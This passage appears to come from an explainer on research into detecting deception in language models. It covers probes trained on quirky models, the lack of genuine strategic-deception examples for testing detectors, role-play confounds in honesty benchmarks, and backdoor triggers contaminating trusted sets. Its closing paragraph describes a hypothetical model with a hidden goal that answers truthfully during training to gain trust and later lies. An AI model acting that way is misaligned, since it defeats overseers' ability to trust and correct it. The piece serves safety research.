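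The quirky models give some support to the idea that the truth remains available inside the model. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and used them to predict the right answers to Bob's hard ones. The best kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for probes that had learned Bob's answers and 0.87 for probes trained on Alice's hard questions. It recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two. However, these models were trained to give both true and false answers, which may have made them more likely to keep track of the truth.

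FAR.AI's team acknowledges that a probe can pick up the wrong feature and fail on new kinds of input. The team thinks this problem is under-explored and wants much larger and more varied tests.

### The shortage of known deception

Smith and colleagues object that nobody has the right examples for such tests. Developers can build a misfit detector without any examples of deception, which is an advantage. But to test whether it works, they still need examples of actual strategic deception, not just something that resembles it.

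An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, without planning to change what they believe. A model that gives false answers whenever it sees a certain name may also be acting on a trained reflex. To tell reflex from strategy, researchers have to change what the target of the deception believes and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, a dog that whines to get into the garden, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, has probably just learned that whining opens doors. By this standard, Bob's rule and the deployment tag look like reflexes, so high AUROCs on them are weak evidence that a detector would catch strategic deception. FAR.AI's physics model may also have learned its denials as a habit.

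Role-play causes another problem, because writing a liar's dialogue isn't an attempt to deceive the reader. One honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied as if writing a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice before giving the false assurance. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often named AI safety researchers.

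A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and had great difficulty getting Gemini to drop the claim. In that context, "I am Qwen" may be a sincere mistake, although a researcher who knew the truth might label it a lie.

They consider several ways around these problems. One is to take labels from a model's written reasoning, which sometimes states an intent to deceive. They think this works for current models, but a detector tested only on such cases might recognise the written statement and miss deception the model never writes down. Another is to train a known belief into a model and then have it lie about that belief. Researchers would still have to confirm that the model holds the belief, which is hard if the model has learned to hide it. Studying models that take actions seems more promising to them, because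 an action can contradict what a model says, but there are also more innocent explanations to rule out.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors work on strategic deception, not that the detectors will fail. The lack of a test matters because a developer needs good evidence before pausing a deployment over an alarm, especially if deception is rare and most alarms are therefore false.

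They also question whether deception must leave a common internal trace. In an extreme case, a model could be a huge table of stored answers. It would look up lies and truths in the same way, so nothing inside it would distinguish them. Real models don't work like this, but a lie that a model has practised often enough might need little more than recall.

### When deception is part of the normal pattern

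A detector would also miss practised deception if that deception made up enough of its trusted examples. In the vault example, suppose tampering accounts for 3% of the trusted cases instead of 0.5%, while $\varepsilon$ is still 1%. The other reasons cover only 97% of the cases, less than the required 99%, so every candidate for the full set of good reasons includes tampering, and the detector would accept the next case of it as normal.

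Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect in an image classifier. They added pictures containing the backdoor's trigger to the trusted set and tested a version of their method that compares each new picture with one class at a time. Its AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.968 when these pictures made up 2% of the trusted set, and to 0.878 when they made up 5%. Adding pictures with a different trigger had no effect, because the classifier used a different mechanism for them.

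Developers could remove such pictures if they knew what the trigger looked like. A trusted set taken from a model already pursuing a hidden goal would be much harder to clean. Such a model might give true answers throughout training because they helped it gain trust, then give a false one when that served the goal better. Both would come from the same habit of choosing whatever helps the goal. Checking the trusted answers for errors would not reveal this habit, because they would all be true.
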